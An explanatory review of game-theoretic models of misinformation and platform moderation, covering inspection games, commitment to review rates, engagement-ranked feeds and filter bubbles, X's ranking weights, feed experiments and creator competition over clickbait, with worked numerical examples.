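# Game-theoretic models of misinformation and platform moderation: what equilibrium analysis adds to empirical studies

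## How a game model describes moderation

Social media platforms moderate content by removing, labelling, demoting or slowing the spread of posts, or by penalising the people who write them. Much of this moderation targets misinformation, which is false or misleading content, whether or not the person posting it intends to deceive. A small but growing number of economists and computer scientists study moderation with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. They do so because a moderation rule usually changes several things at once. People post differently under a new rule, readers judge the remaining posts differently, and the platform may respond to both by rearranging its feed or enforcing the rule less strictly than it had planned. Most empirical studies measure one of these reactions while the others stay fixed. With a game model, researchers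 can work out how people and platforms will behave once everyone has adjusted.

### The parts of a model

To write down a game, a modeller lists the players and specifies, for each one, what they can do, what they know when they do it, when they act, and how much they gain or lose under every combination of choices. These gains and losses, called payoffs, can include anything a player cares about, not just money, provided the modeller is willing to put a number on it.

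The usual players are a sender, users and a platform. The sender produces or first posts the content, and may be a news outlet, a professional creator or an ordinary account. Users see the content and decide whether to believe, check, share or criticise it. The platform sets the moderation rule, and if it relies on advertising revenue, its payoff rises with engagement (clicks, shares, likes and comments). Some questions need more players. *Misinformation Regulation in the Presence of Competition between Social Media Platforms* (Sasaki and Langbort, 2024) includes competing platforms, because a popular platform may avoid strict rules for fear of losing users to a laxer one. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026) mentions an earlier model in which a government gives platforms incentives to reveal truthful information. The choice of players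 matters because leaving someone out amounts to assuming that their behaviour will not change.

Ng and Taylor (2025), in *Moderating Content-Hosting Platforms*, supply a compact specimen. Their sender might be an influencer whom a company pays to promote a product that is either good or worthless. The game runs in this order:

1. A moderator announces the probability *I* with which it will inspect a post.
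2. The sender decides whether to pay the cost of joining the platform.
3. A sender who has joined learns whether the product is good, then chooses what to claim and how much visible effort to put into the post (a better script, clearer graphics).
4. The moderator inspects at the announced rate and deletes any false claim it finds.
5. A user sees the claim and the effort, but not the truth, and decides whether to buy.

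The sender earns *v* if the user buys, whatever the product's quality, and bears the cost of the effort whether or not the user buys. The user wants to buy only a good product and would not buy without more information.

### Best responses and equilibrium

A player's best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's choice is a best response to the others', so that nobody gains by changing course alone. Where some players lack information that others have, as Ng and Taylor's user does, the corresponding idea is a Bayesian–Nash equilibrium. Players then act on beliefs, which they update by Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. (Ng and Taylor use a stricter version suited to games in which players take turns.)

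In equilibrium, a sender with a good product puts in effort worth *v*(1 − *I*), and a sender with a worthless one admits it and makes no effort. If *v* = 10 and the inspection rate *I* is 30 per cent, the honest sender's effort is worth 7. A liar who copied that effort would collect 10 with probability 0.7, an expected return of 7, which only offsets the effort. Lying therefore gains nothing, so the user is right to trust a post that shows this much effort, and nobody has a reason to change strategy.

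If the inspection rate rises to 50 per cent, the honest sender's effort falls to 5. Economists call this comparative statics, which means changing one feature of a model and comparing the new equilibrium with the old. Inspection and honest effort are strategic substitutes here, meaning that when one player does more, another wants to do less. Inspection helps persuade the user, so the honest sender makes less effort. With strategic complements, more from one player makes others want to do more, as when people share a story more readily because their friends have shared it. Complements tend to amplify the initial effect of a rule, while substitutes tend to dampen it.

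Ng and Taylor also describe inspection and effort as complements, though in a looser sense. Without inspection, an honest sender would have to spend the whole gain of 10 on effort to be credible, so nobody would pay to join. If senders made no effort, users would have no reason to heed their claims unless the moderator inspected every post.

Equilibrium is a fairly demanding assumption. It describes where behavior settles, but not how people get there or how long they take, and some games have several equilibria. Kominers and Shapiro (2024), in *Robust Content Moderation*, do not assume equilibrium. Their moderator can block, flag or secretly rewrite a message, but cannot control what the sender tries to send or how the receiver acts. They look for effects that hold whatever the sender and receiver do, and find that these come only from removing information. For example, a platform can stop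 someone from building a bomb by deleting the instructions in every form, including disguised versions. But if a claim about vaccine safety contains no information, deleting it cannot prevent anyone from acting as though they had read it. This approach identifies what a moderator can guarantee, but does not predict what will probably happen.

### A worked example: reviewing posts

A smaller game with one sender and one platform can illustrate most of these ideas with numbers. The sender chooses between a true post, which has a payoff of 0, and a false one, which has a payoff of 1 if it escapes review and −4 if the platform reviews it. Review always detects a falsehood but lowers the platform's payoff by 1. A false post that escapes review lowers the platform's payoff by 5. Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own.

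| | Sender posts the truth | Sender posts a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| **Platform reviews** | sender 0, platform −1 | sender −4, platform −1 |
| **Platform does not review** | sender 0, platform 0 | sender 1, platform −5 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the platform always reviewed, the sender would always tell the truth, so reviewing would be wasted effort. If the platform stopped reviewing, the sender would lie, and reviewing would be worthwhile again. Each side therefore has to choose at random, and the remaining task is to find the probability of each choice.

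If the platform reviews a post with probability *c*, a lie earns the sender (1 − *c*) − 4*c*, or 1 − 5*c*, on average, and the truth earns 0. The sender always lies if *c* is below 1/5 and never lies if *c* is above it, and in either case the platform would have a reason to change its rate. The sender is willing to mix lies and truth only when *c* = 1/5. If the sender lies with probability *s*, the platform loses 1 by reviewing and an average of 5*s* by not reviewing, and these losses are equal at *s* = 1/5. In equilibrium, then, the platform reviews one post in five, and one post in five is false. Neither side has to randomize deliberately for this to happen. For example, the platform would be in the same position if it faced many senders, a fifth of whom always lied.

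A user who knows the odds can apply Bayes's rule. Out of 100 posts, 20 are false and review catches 4 of them, which leaves 16 false posts among 96. The chance that a surviving post is false is therefore 1 in 6, down from 1 in 5. (Researchers call the rise in trust in unmarked content, when a platform removes or labels some of the false content, the implied truth effect.)

Suppose the platform makes the penalty harsher, so that a reviewed lie costs the sender 9. A lie then earns 1 − 10*c*, the break-even review rate drops to 1/10, and the platform reviews one post in ten. The rate of lying stays at 1/5 because it depends only on the platform's own costs of 1 and 5, which have not changed. Users are slightly worse off, since 20 posts in 100 are still false and review catches 2 of them instead of 4. The platform is no better off, because it spends less on review but suffers more harm, and its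 average loss stays at 1 per post.

Theorists call this an inspection game. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, lists arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion among the applications. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, uses the term "strategic incentive effect" for the odd pattern in which a player's own incentives change only the other side's behaviour. Reducing lying in this game therefore requires raising the platform's stake in catching it. If a regulator's fines raised the platform's loss on an unreviewed falsehood from 5 to 10, the rate of lying would fall to 1/10. With the penalty for lying at its original level, the platform would still review one post in five.

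### Publishing the review rate

The analysis so far assumes that the platform decides, post by post, whether review is worthwhile. If it can instead announce a review rate in advance and senders believe it, it has what game theorists call commitment. With the original penalty, any announced rate above 1/5 then ends the lying. At 21 per cent, a lie earns 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, which is less than an honest post earns. The platform spends 0.21 per post on review and suffers no harm, whereas before it lost 1 per post.

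Von Stengel proves the result for a general class of two-by-two games. The inspector commits to the same inspection rate that would have prevailed without commitment, the other side complies, and the inspector ends up better off while the other side is no worse off. At exactly the break-even rate the sender is indifferent between honesty and lying, but the inspector can make honesty strictly better by inspecting very slightly more often. Whether punishment works in this game also depends on whether the platform can commit. If it can, and a reviewed lie loses the sender 9, any published rate above 1/10 keeps the sender honest, so the harsher penalty halves the review rate needed.

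A platform's commitment to review posts is hard to make credible. Once everyone tells the truth, reviews cost money and find nothing, so the platform is tempted to skip them. Von Stengel imagines an inspector who uses a roulette wheel to decide whether to inspect, with odds that outsiders can verify. A platform would need some equivalent, perhaps an outside audit or a legal duty. Meta's Oversight Board, modelled loosely on the US Supreme Court, issued its first decisions in January 2021 and is a real attempt at self-restraint. *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point* ranks it as the most assertive step towards an institution of this kind. However, the Board rules on disputed cases and does not set how many posts Meta reviews.

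### What an experiment on a few users would find

The platform might test the harsher penalty before adopting it. It picks one sender in a hundred at random and tells them that a reviewed lie will now cost 9, while the penalty for everyone else stays at 4. The reviewers do not know who is in the test, and too few senders are involved to give them a reason to review more or less often, so the review rate stays at 1/5. For the chosen senders a lie now earns 1 − 10/5 = −1, and they stop lying. Everyone else still lies about 20 per cent of the time, so the measured effect is a fall from 20 per cent to zero. The platform then applies the penalty to everyone, the review rate gradually falls to 1/10, and lying returns to 20 per cent.

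The test was sound, but it measured only how senders respond to a penalty at a given review rate, which is one half of the equilibrium calculation. If the platform had been bound to a rate just above 1/5, the test would have correctly predicted the result of applying the rule to everyone. It could not show whether reviewers would keep up their effort under the general rule. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) makes the same distinction. It calls an effect partial when the other side's behaviour is taken as given, and uses "equilibrium effect" for one that accounts for how each side's behaviour depends on the other's.

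Small tests can also miss how users influence one another. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a nationwide US Facebook experiment in which users could share that they had voted and see how many others had. The direct effect was 60,000 additional votes, and influence on friends added another 280,000. The total was more than five times the direct effect, which is a clear case of strategic complements.

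One remedy is to randomise whole clusters of connected users. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) studied a change in how viewers reply to "stories". Randomising individual viewers detected no effect on the people who create stories, since each creator had viewers in both groups. Randomising by cluster revealed a 1.2 per cent drop in the number of active creators who received feedback, and a 0.25 per cent drop in daily active creators. However, cluster randomisation still misses responses to the platform as a whole, such as changes in the budget for reviewers or in what an outlet writes for all users.

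The difference between the two kinds of effect can change whether a study finds a benefit or a harm. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with college students in which social media raised welfare on the standard measure but lowered it once the researchers counted the effects on non-users.

Few outsiders can run even the small test. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that large platforms experiment constantly but seldom disclose the results, and collaborate with only a handful of academics. They propose experimenting instead on open platforms such as Bluesky, where independent researchers can alter working feeds and moderation services themselves.

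### Two ways of using data

Structural estimation means using data to estimate the payoffs in a model, so that one can simulate a policy nobody has tried. Suppose an analyst does not know how much a sender loses when a lie is reviewed, but can observe the same sender under different review rates. If the sender stops lying once the rate passes 1/5, the loss must be four times the gain, because a gain of 1 with probability 4/5 balances a loss of 4 with probability 1/5. The analyst estimates the platform's costs in a similar way, then changes the penalty and solves the game again to forecast the result. Real senders differ, so in practice the analyst estimates a distribution of losses. The forecast depends on the game's assumptions, and economists have long disagreed about whether that is acceptable. Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, describe one camp that distrusts the assumptions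 and another that stresses how little researchers can learn from an experiment about programmes that do not yet exist. Researchers can combine the two approaches, for instance by estimating the model on one part of an experiment's data and testing its forecasts on the rest.

Difference-in-differences requires no model of payoffs. The analyst compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. Suppose a platform introduces a penalty in one country, where the false share of posts falls from 20 to 12 per cent, while in a neighbouring country without the penalty it falls from 20 to 18 per cent. The estimated effect is 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points. This estimate is right only if the two countries would have changed in parallel without the rule. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that roll-outs are often not random, and a platform may well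 have chosen the first country because problems were growing there. The comparison would also be biased if senders moved their activity to the neighbouring country. The advantage over the one-in-a-hundred test is that the whole country adjusts to the rule, including reviewers. In the inspection example, such a study would correctly find no change in lying, but the analyst might wrongly conclude that senders ignore penalties. Senders respond sharply to the penalty, but the cut in reviewing offsets their response.

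### Four ways to check a model

Researchers can examine a model's assumptions, test its comparative statics, and compare it with rival explanations and with data not used to build it. Experimenters have run some of these checks on the inspection game, with mixed results.

The model assumes that senders know, or correctly guess, how often the platform reviews. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, examined such beliefs with 675 subjects in groups of three. One member of each group could take money intended for a charity, knowing the sanction but not the chance of detection, which another member, the enforcer, had chosen. When a person rather than a computer had set the sanction, enforcers chose more monitoring at higher sanctions. The potential takers did not anticipate this, and their guesses about the chance of detection barely changed with the sanction. The experiment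 does not refute the example above, which is a different game, because the enforcers in the experiment saw the sanction before they chose. But it does give reason to doubt that senders keep track of enforcement they cannot see.

Comparative statics are often the easiest predictions to test, because testing the direction of a change requires less precise data than testing a level. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play an inspection game with real money, in which a theft gained 5 points and the punishment was either 6 or 25 points. In equilibrium, the heavier punishment should have cut inspection from 83 to 20 per cent and left theft at 50 per cent. Inspection fell by less than predicted, and theft also fell instead of staying the same.

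Warin (2025), in *Mis-, Dis-, and Malinformation*, builds a Bayesian game in which telling the truth lowers a player's payoff, and offers well-known episodes as validation, including Cold War disinformation, the 2016 US election and the Covid-19 pandemic. These episodes illustrate the model but are a weak check on it, because their outcomes were already known when it was built and were unlikely to contradict it. A much stronger test would estimate the payoffs in one country or period and use them to forecast behaviour in another.

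For Rauhut and Junker, the rival to the equilibrium model was Gary Becker's older economic model of crime, which treats the chance of detection as fixed. Becker's model predicts the fall in theft but doesn't explain the fall in inspection, so neither it nor the equilibrium accounts for the whole pattern. Rauhut and Junker then simulated people with limited rationality, some who misjudge how others behave and some who make random errors in their decisions, and concluded that their subjects did both. A model of moderation nearly always has a rival like Becker's, in which senders react to the penalty and nobody else reacts. Both models would predict less lying when a rule is tested on one sender in a hundred, but their predictions would differ on how much reviewing the platform does once the rule covers everyone. An analyst who wants to choose between them therefore needs data on the reviewers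 as well as the posts.

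## Feeds ranked for engagement

A feed is the list of posts a user sees on opening a social media app. The first feeds put the newest posts from followed accounts at the top. Most large platforms now rank posts by how likely the user is to click, like, share or reply, and they include posts from accounts the user does not follow. Critics argue that this creates filter bubbles, in which people mainly see content from others who share their views, and that misinformation spreads easily inside them. In *A Model of Online Misinformation*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024) study a platform that seeks only to maximize engagement. In their model, the platform creates a filter bubble for unreliable articles but connects all users for reliable ones.

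### The sharing game

The game follows one article about a question with two possible answers, such as whether the left-wing or the right-wing candidate is better qualified for office. Each user starts with a belief *b*, the probability they give to the right-wing answer. The article has three features:

- **Reliability**, *r*, runs from 0 to 1. Users can judge it from things like the source and the headline. An article of reliability *r* is truthful with probability φ(*r*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *r* does.
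- **Message** is either left-wing or right-wing, and users can see which.
- **Veracity** is either truthful or misinformation, and users cannot see which.

An article's message matches the correct answer with probability *p* > 1/2 if the article is truthful and *q* ≤ 1/2 if it is misinformation, so misinformation is at best as accurate as a coin flip.

The platform gives the article to one user, who can share it, ignore it or dislike it. Sharing passes it on to all of that user's connections, who then face the same choice. "Dislike" covers any public criticism, such as a downvote or a disparaging comment. The payoffs are:

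| Choice | Article is truthful | Article is misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignore** | 0 | 0 |
| **Dislike** | −*c̃* | *ũ* − *c̃* |
| **Share** | *u* + κ*S* − *dD* | −*c* + κ*S* − *dD* |

Here *S* is the number of the user's connections who share the article in turn, and *D* is the number who dislike it. Users gain *u* from sharing something true and lose *c* from sharing misinformation. Each reshare adds κ to the user's payoff, and each dislike subtracts *d*. Criticising an article takes effort *c̃* and brings satisfaction *ũ* if the article is misinformation. Since *ũ* is larger than *c̃*, criticising a false article brings a net gain.

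Before choosing, the user works out the probability π that the article is truthful. For a right-wing article, Bayes's rule gives

π = φ*A* / (φ*A* + (1 − φ)*B*), where *A* = *pb* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) and *B* = *qb* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*).

This user believes that a truthful article has a right-wing message with probability *A*, and that a piece of misinformation has one with probability *B*.

This example of the formula is adapted from one in the paper, with one of the costs changed. Half of the *N* users are left-wing, with *b* = 1/4, and half are right-wing, with *b* = 3/4. A right-wing article arrives from a source whose articles are truthful one time in three. Truthful articles always point to the correct answer (*p* = 1), and misinformation does so half the time (*q* = 1/2). For a right-wing user, *A* is 3/4 and *B* is 1/2, so π is 3/7, or about 43 per cent. For a left-wing user, *A* is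 1/4, so π is 20 per cent. Both users reason correctly about the same article, but they disagree because they started with different beliefs.

### Cutoffs and complements

As π rises, the payoff from sharing rises and the payoff from disliking falls, while the payoff from ignoring stays at zero. For a right-wing article, π rises with *b*, so a user's best response is always a cutoff strategy: the user dislikes the article if *b* is below one level, shares it if *b* is above a second, higher level, and ignores it in between. Acemoglu and colleagues prove, as part of their Theorem 1, that every equilibrium takes this form.

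In the example, suppose *u*, *c* and *ũ* all equal 1, *c̃* equals 3/4, and κ and *d* both equal 1/(2*N*). Users then gain from disliking the article whenever π is below 1/4, so the left-wing users dislike it. A right-wing user's expected utility from sharing it is 3/7 − 4/7, or about −0.14, before anyone reacts. If the left-wing half of users never see the article and all the right-wing users share it, the reshares add 0.25, which raises the total to about 0.11 and makes sharing worthwhile.

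Sharing the article is worthwhile only because other people share it too, which makes sharing a strategic complement. Each person who refrains from disliking it also lowers everyone else's risk. The game therefore has several equilibria. In another equilibrium, every right-wing user ignores the article because they expect the rest to ignore it. Acemoglu and colleagues show that there is always a most-sharing and a least-sharing equilibrium, and that in both, people share more when articles are more reliable or more sensational (a higher κ) and less when dislikes hurt more. They suggest that articles that are both unreliable and sensational could explain two findings that seem to conflict: attentive users do not typically share content from unreliable sources, yet false news has spread further than true news on social media.

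### Choosing the audience

The platform is now a player that chooses, for each article, who will see what others share. Its payoff is the expected fraction of users who share the article. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform can sort users fairly precisely by their views, that users know how it connects them, and that users play the equilibrium with the most sharing. Under these assumptions, the best network for the platform always consists of "islands". Any two users on the same island are connected with the same probability, and any two on different islands are connected with another probability that is no higher. A wider gap between these probabilities means greater homophily, the degree to which content passes between users with similar views.

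Homophily affects engagement in two opposing ways. Users are less careful about what they share with a like-minded audience, because few people in it will call out a false article. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the discipline effect. But an article that stays within one like-minded group reaches fewer people, which they call the circulation effect. Their Theorem 2 compares networks with the same average number of connections. More homophily raises engagement with articles below some level of reliability, where the discipline effect is stronger, and lowers it above a second, higher level, where the circulation effect is stronger. Between the two levels, more homophily could raise or lower engagement.

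In Theorem 3, the platform can design the network freely, and the ambiguity disappears. If the article's reliability is below a single threshold, the platform puts the users most opposed to the article in a separate group with no links to the rest. Above that threshold, it connects all users to one another.

If the platform in the example connected all *N* users, the right-wing users would receive *N*/2 reshares and *N*/2 dislikes, which cancel out. Sharing would again be worth −0.14 to them, so they would ignore the article and it would not spread. If the platform hides the article from the left-wing users, half of all users share it. If the source becomes more reliable, so that two in five of its articles are truthful, a left-wing user's π reaches 1/4. Left-wing users then no longer gain from disliking, and one who expects everyone else to share will just break even by sharing too. From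 that point, the platform does best by connecting all users.

Polarisation raises the threshold. If the two camps hold beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 1/4 and 3/4, left-wing users share only if the source is truthful at least 62.5 per cent of the time, up from 40 per cent. Divisive topics, where people infer more about veracity from the message, also raise it. A platform serving a polarised public therefore builds filter bubbles for a wider range of articles. Its most left-wing users see every left-wing article, however unreliable, but only the right-wing articles that clear the threshold, and the reverse holds for its most right-wing users.

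Filter bubbles do not necessarily make people more divided. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (Chitiva and Hernández, 2026) models a platform that chooses who sees whose posts. The platform's users want to act in line with one another and do not try to infer how it selects their feeds. In some cases, their actions differ less when each camp sees only its own posts than when each sees only the other camp's, because segregation makes each camp uniform and so removes one source of disagreement.

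Besides rules that remove false articles, reveal their origins or set the platform a target, Acemoglu and colleagues consider regulating the feed itself by capping the ratio of links within islands to links between them. For unreliable articles, any cap above a certain level brings users' beliefs closer to the truth on average. They give no such guarantee for tighter caps, because more homophily can either raise or lower engagement.

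The platform's incentive to build a bubble depends on the assumption about which equilibrium occurs. If users in the example settled on the least-sharing equilibrium, nobody would share the article even inside the bubble, so the platform would gain nothing by building one.

### The formula X uses

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, object that models of this kind treat the algorithm as an abstract policy, and so cannot identify which part of a recommender system is responsible or what a platform should change. They analyzed the recommender used by X, formerly Twitter, which published most of its recommendation code in March 2023. For each visit, the software gathered about 1,500 candidate posts and predicted the probability that the user would reply to, repost or like each one. It then ranked the posts by a weighted sum of these probabilities, with weights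 of 13.5 for replies, 1 for reposts and 0.5 for likes.

Li and Gao trace the problem to ranking posts by a sum, which lets one kind of reaction make up for a lack of another. A rise of 54 percentage points in a post's predicted chance of a like adds as much to its score as a rise of 2 points in its predicted chance of a reply. This would help unreliable sources if they draw more one-click reactions, and they seem to. Li and Gao compared posts with the same total engagement, using a dataset of 40 million posts about the 2024 US election. Of all replies, reposts and quotes, replies made up 33 per cent for posts linking to low-credibility sites and 46 per cent for posts linking to mainstream news.

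The researchers could not change X's formula, so they rebuilt it and ran a simulation calibrated to the same data. They put 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 high-credibility posts through five scoring rules, 100 times each. An average-scoring post received about 100 views. The most effective rule, a threshold rule, held down a post's score until the software predicted enough replies and quotes. It cut the exposure of low-credibility posts, relative to high-credibility ones, by about 38 views per post. Halving the weight on replies raised their relative exposure by 1.5 views. The researchers also tried 2,083 sets of weights. About three-quarters favoured low-credibility posts, and none achieved 80 per cent of the threshold rule's reduction.

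This shows which component matters, but the practical effect looks modest. The threshold rule lowered low-credibility posts' share of total exposure by about 8 per cent at most. It also does not detect falsehood. Li and Gao looked at 851 posts to which X users had attached fact-checking notes, and found that these posts relied less on one-click reactions than similar posts did, so the rule would demote them slightly less. Even without the rule, low-credibility posts received on average about a third as many impressions as high-credibility ones, according to X's own records.

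The simulation doesn't test Theorem 3 either, because its score determines how many people see a post, whereas the theorem concerns whether those people agree with it. The simulated users also react at fixed rates, and Li and Gao say that their estimates describe the immediate change and not a new long-run equilibrium. The same limit applies to their claim that the threshold rule wouldn't reduce a platform's engagement. If posters learned that replies could bring them a wider audience, many would presumably start writing posts that provoke replies.

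### When opponents are good for business

Acemoglu and colleagues count a hostile comment as a dislike, which hurts the person who shared the article and earns the platform nothing. The assumption that the platform earns nothing is a weak point in the game, because X's formula gave its largest weight to replies, including angry ones.

A platform that profits from arguments has a reason to let some opponents into the bubble. In the example, a right-wing user inside the bubble gains 0.11 by sharing, so sharing stays worthwhile until about 43 per cent of the left-wing camp send hostile replies. A platform that earned as much from a hostile reply as from a share would therefore want a partly mixed audience, even for an article that is truthful only one time in three. If posters enjoy the attention that arguments bring, *d* is close to zero or negative, and the discipline effect disappears.

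Two studies of X suggest that this matters in practice. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values in posts from the feeds of 715 American users, collected in September and October 2024, with the values those users professed in a questionnaire. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, while posts the algorithm amplified tended to clash with them. The researchers think replies are the reason. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) reports that replies were only 6.8 per cent of interactions, but they were where people engaged with content that went against their values, and X's software seems to have weighted them heavily. The study by Epstein and colleagues is observational, so it cannot show that replies caused the mismatch.

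Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's engagement ranking in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They found that, compared with a chronological feed, it amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side.

Neither result looks much like an island of agreement. Users saw more of what they objected to, especially in the Epstein study. The audit is less clear on this point because hostile posts about the other side can also circulate among people who agree with them. The results also fit poorly with Li and Gao's classification, which treats replies as the thoughtful kind of engagement. A rule that requires replies might demote unreliable websites but also promote quarrels.

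### Changing one user's feed

The best-known feed experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns both platforms. In one experiment, Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Li and Gao note that in another experiment, Nyhan and colleagues reduced how much Facebook users saw from like-minded sources, and attitudes again did not measurably change.

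Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its feed during the first experiment, after the election, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The published analysis did not account for these changes. For part of the study, the experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed meant to limit misinformation more than usual, so it is a poor guide to how Facebook's ranking normally affects misinformation.

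Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's help. They randomly assigned users to the ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among users who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Switching the ranked feed off had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed party identification or hostility between the parties.

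A plausible explanation for the asymmetry is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped. If so, the earlier null result from Meta does not show that ranking has no political effect, because its participants had already spent years with a ranked feed. The sharing game leaves out this lasting effect. Its platform redraws the whole network for each article, but real users keep lists of accounts they follow, and earlier feeds influence those lists.

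Other researchers have altered the ranking without switching it off. In an experiment on X, they used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. According to Tech Policy Press, in *Algorithms shift polarization why does policy still miss the real problem*, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees cooler. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports three experiments with YouTube recommendations, one on gun policy and two on the minimum wage. Participants received either slanted or balanced recommendations, and the difference did little to polarise them.

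All of these experiments measure how a user responds to a changed feed, and none of them tests Theorem 3. The discipline effect depends on who sees the posts a user shares, but the experimenters changed what the user saw. When a Facebook user was switched to a chronological feed, most of their friends' feeds stayed the same. Those friends were as likely as before to applaud or criticise, so the user had much the same reasons to share or hold back. The experimenters also set the feed themselves, so their results cannot show which feed the platform would have chosen for a given article.

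Most of these studies measure shifts in political attitudes, but Acemoglu and colleagues consider a different harm when they evaluate regulation. They assume that misinformation is pure noise, and that it harms users by taking up attention they would otherwise give to something more informative. People could suffer that harm without moving left or right, so a null result on attitudes is not evidence against the model.

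Researchers could test Theorem 2 by taking whole communities of connected users, making the audiences in some of them more politically mixed, and counting shares. Users in the mixed communities should share fewer unreliable articles and more reliable ones. The predicted rise in reliable sharing is the more useful test, since almost any theory of echo chambers would predict the drop in unreliable sharing.

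An audit could test the theorem's prediction about the platform by checking whether unreliable articles reach more like-minded audiences than reliable ones, especially on divisive topics. Existing audits come close to this test. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used automated accounts trained on Democratic or Republican content to collect more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks. The two kinds of account differed systematically in the partisan content they received, and the differences were asymmetrical. Theorem 3 would produce an asymmetry only if one side's articles were less reliable or its users held stronger views, and a count of partisan videos alone cannot establish either condition.

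Even a positive audit result could be explained by users' preferences rather than by the ranking algorithm. Penn Engineering's *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* describes a review in *Nature* that concluded that only a small fraction of people encounter false and radical content online. David Rothschild, a co-author of the review, says that personal preferences, not algorithms, lead people to it. If he is right, unreliable articles would have like-minded audiences on any platform, including one with a chronological feed. To separate the two explanations, an auditor would have to compare an article's audience under ranking with the audience it would have reached through users' own choices of whom to follow.

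### What people post when ranking rewards it

In the sharing game, no player decides to write the article, so the model cannot show whether ranking changes what people write. The feed experiments have the same gap. Milli and colleagues observe that Meta's experiment does not cover "general equilibrium" effects, such as the possibility that ranking changes what users produce.

In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, published in November, Clementson (2026) treats ranking's effect on the supply of information as the main issue. He argues that ranking works as a selection environment. It rewards some messages, people who post learn what spreads, and the information available to everyone gradually changes. He thinks this is why there can be serious risks to the system as a whole even though findings about short-term persuasion are mixed.

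The argument identifies a real limitation of the experiments, because the treatment and control groups both see posts by people who have adapted to ranked feeds for years. But Clementson claims only that experiments have failed to rule out an effect, which doesn't show that the effect is large. Intuition is also not enough to determine the effect's direction, because creators compete with one another and audiences can leave.

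*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models how creators compete in a feed ranked for engagement. Two or more creators each make one piece of content, choosing its quality and how much it relies on tricks such as clickbait. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Readers like quality and dislike tricks, and they leave if a piece is worth less to them than doing something else. The platform recommends to each reader the most engaging piece that the reader would not reject. A creator's payoff is 1 if recommended and 0 otherwise, minus the effort of making the piece.

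In equilibrium, creators who invest more in quality also use more clickbait, rather than specialising in one or the other. A creator who wants more engagement first adds clickbait, which takes little effort, until any more would drive the reader away. To gain more engagement after that, the creator has to improve quality, which makes the reader willing to tolerate more clickbait. Quality and clickbait are therefore complements within a single creator's choices.

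Penalties that make clickbait more expensive can therefore lower the average quality of content, as Immorlica and colleagues prove. Suppose a reader tolerates one unit of clickbait for each unit of quality, quality costs 1 per unit, and clickbait is free. A creator who spends 0.6 produces 0.6 units of each. If a penalty raises the cost of clickbait to 0.5 per unit, creators spend as much as before because the prize for being recommended has not changed, but 0.6 now buys only 0.4 units of each. Researchers who measured only clickbait would conclude that the penalty had succeeded.

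They also prove that readers can be worse off under engagement ranking than if the platform picked at random from the content readers would accept. This can happen when even effortless content is worth something to readers, because creators competing for engagement add tricks until that value is gone. The platform may also end up with less engagement. Ranking by engagement maximises engagement from a fixed set of posts, but once creators respond to the ranking, ranking by quality can produce more. This comparison is partly hypothetical, since a platform cannot always observe quality.

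The model describes clickbait rather than misinformation. It contains no true or false claims, and a news outlet deciding how much falsehood to publish faces a somewhat different problem. It still supports the core of Clementson's argument, that a ranking rule's effect on a fixed set of posts can be a poor guide to its effect after people adapt. It gives less support to the idea that adaptation simply makes content worse, because competition for engagement also gives creators a reason to invest in quality.

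Immorlica and colleagues checked one prediction against Twitter data and found the expected positive correlation between quality and gaming. This is fairly weak evidence, because skilled professional accounts may be better at both, which would produce the same correlation without the mechanism in the model. A stronger test would follow the same creators through a known change in the ranking formula, such as the weights X published in August 2026, which count a reply at 5 instead of 13.5. Li and Gao estimate that this change would leave the relative exposure of low-credibility posts almost unchanged if everyone kept posting as before. If Clementson is right, people should gradually write fewer posts designed to start arguments, even in chronological feeds, which the new weights do not affect.

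## Removing or labelling only part of the false content

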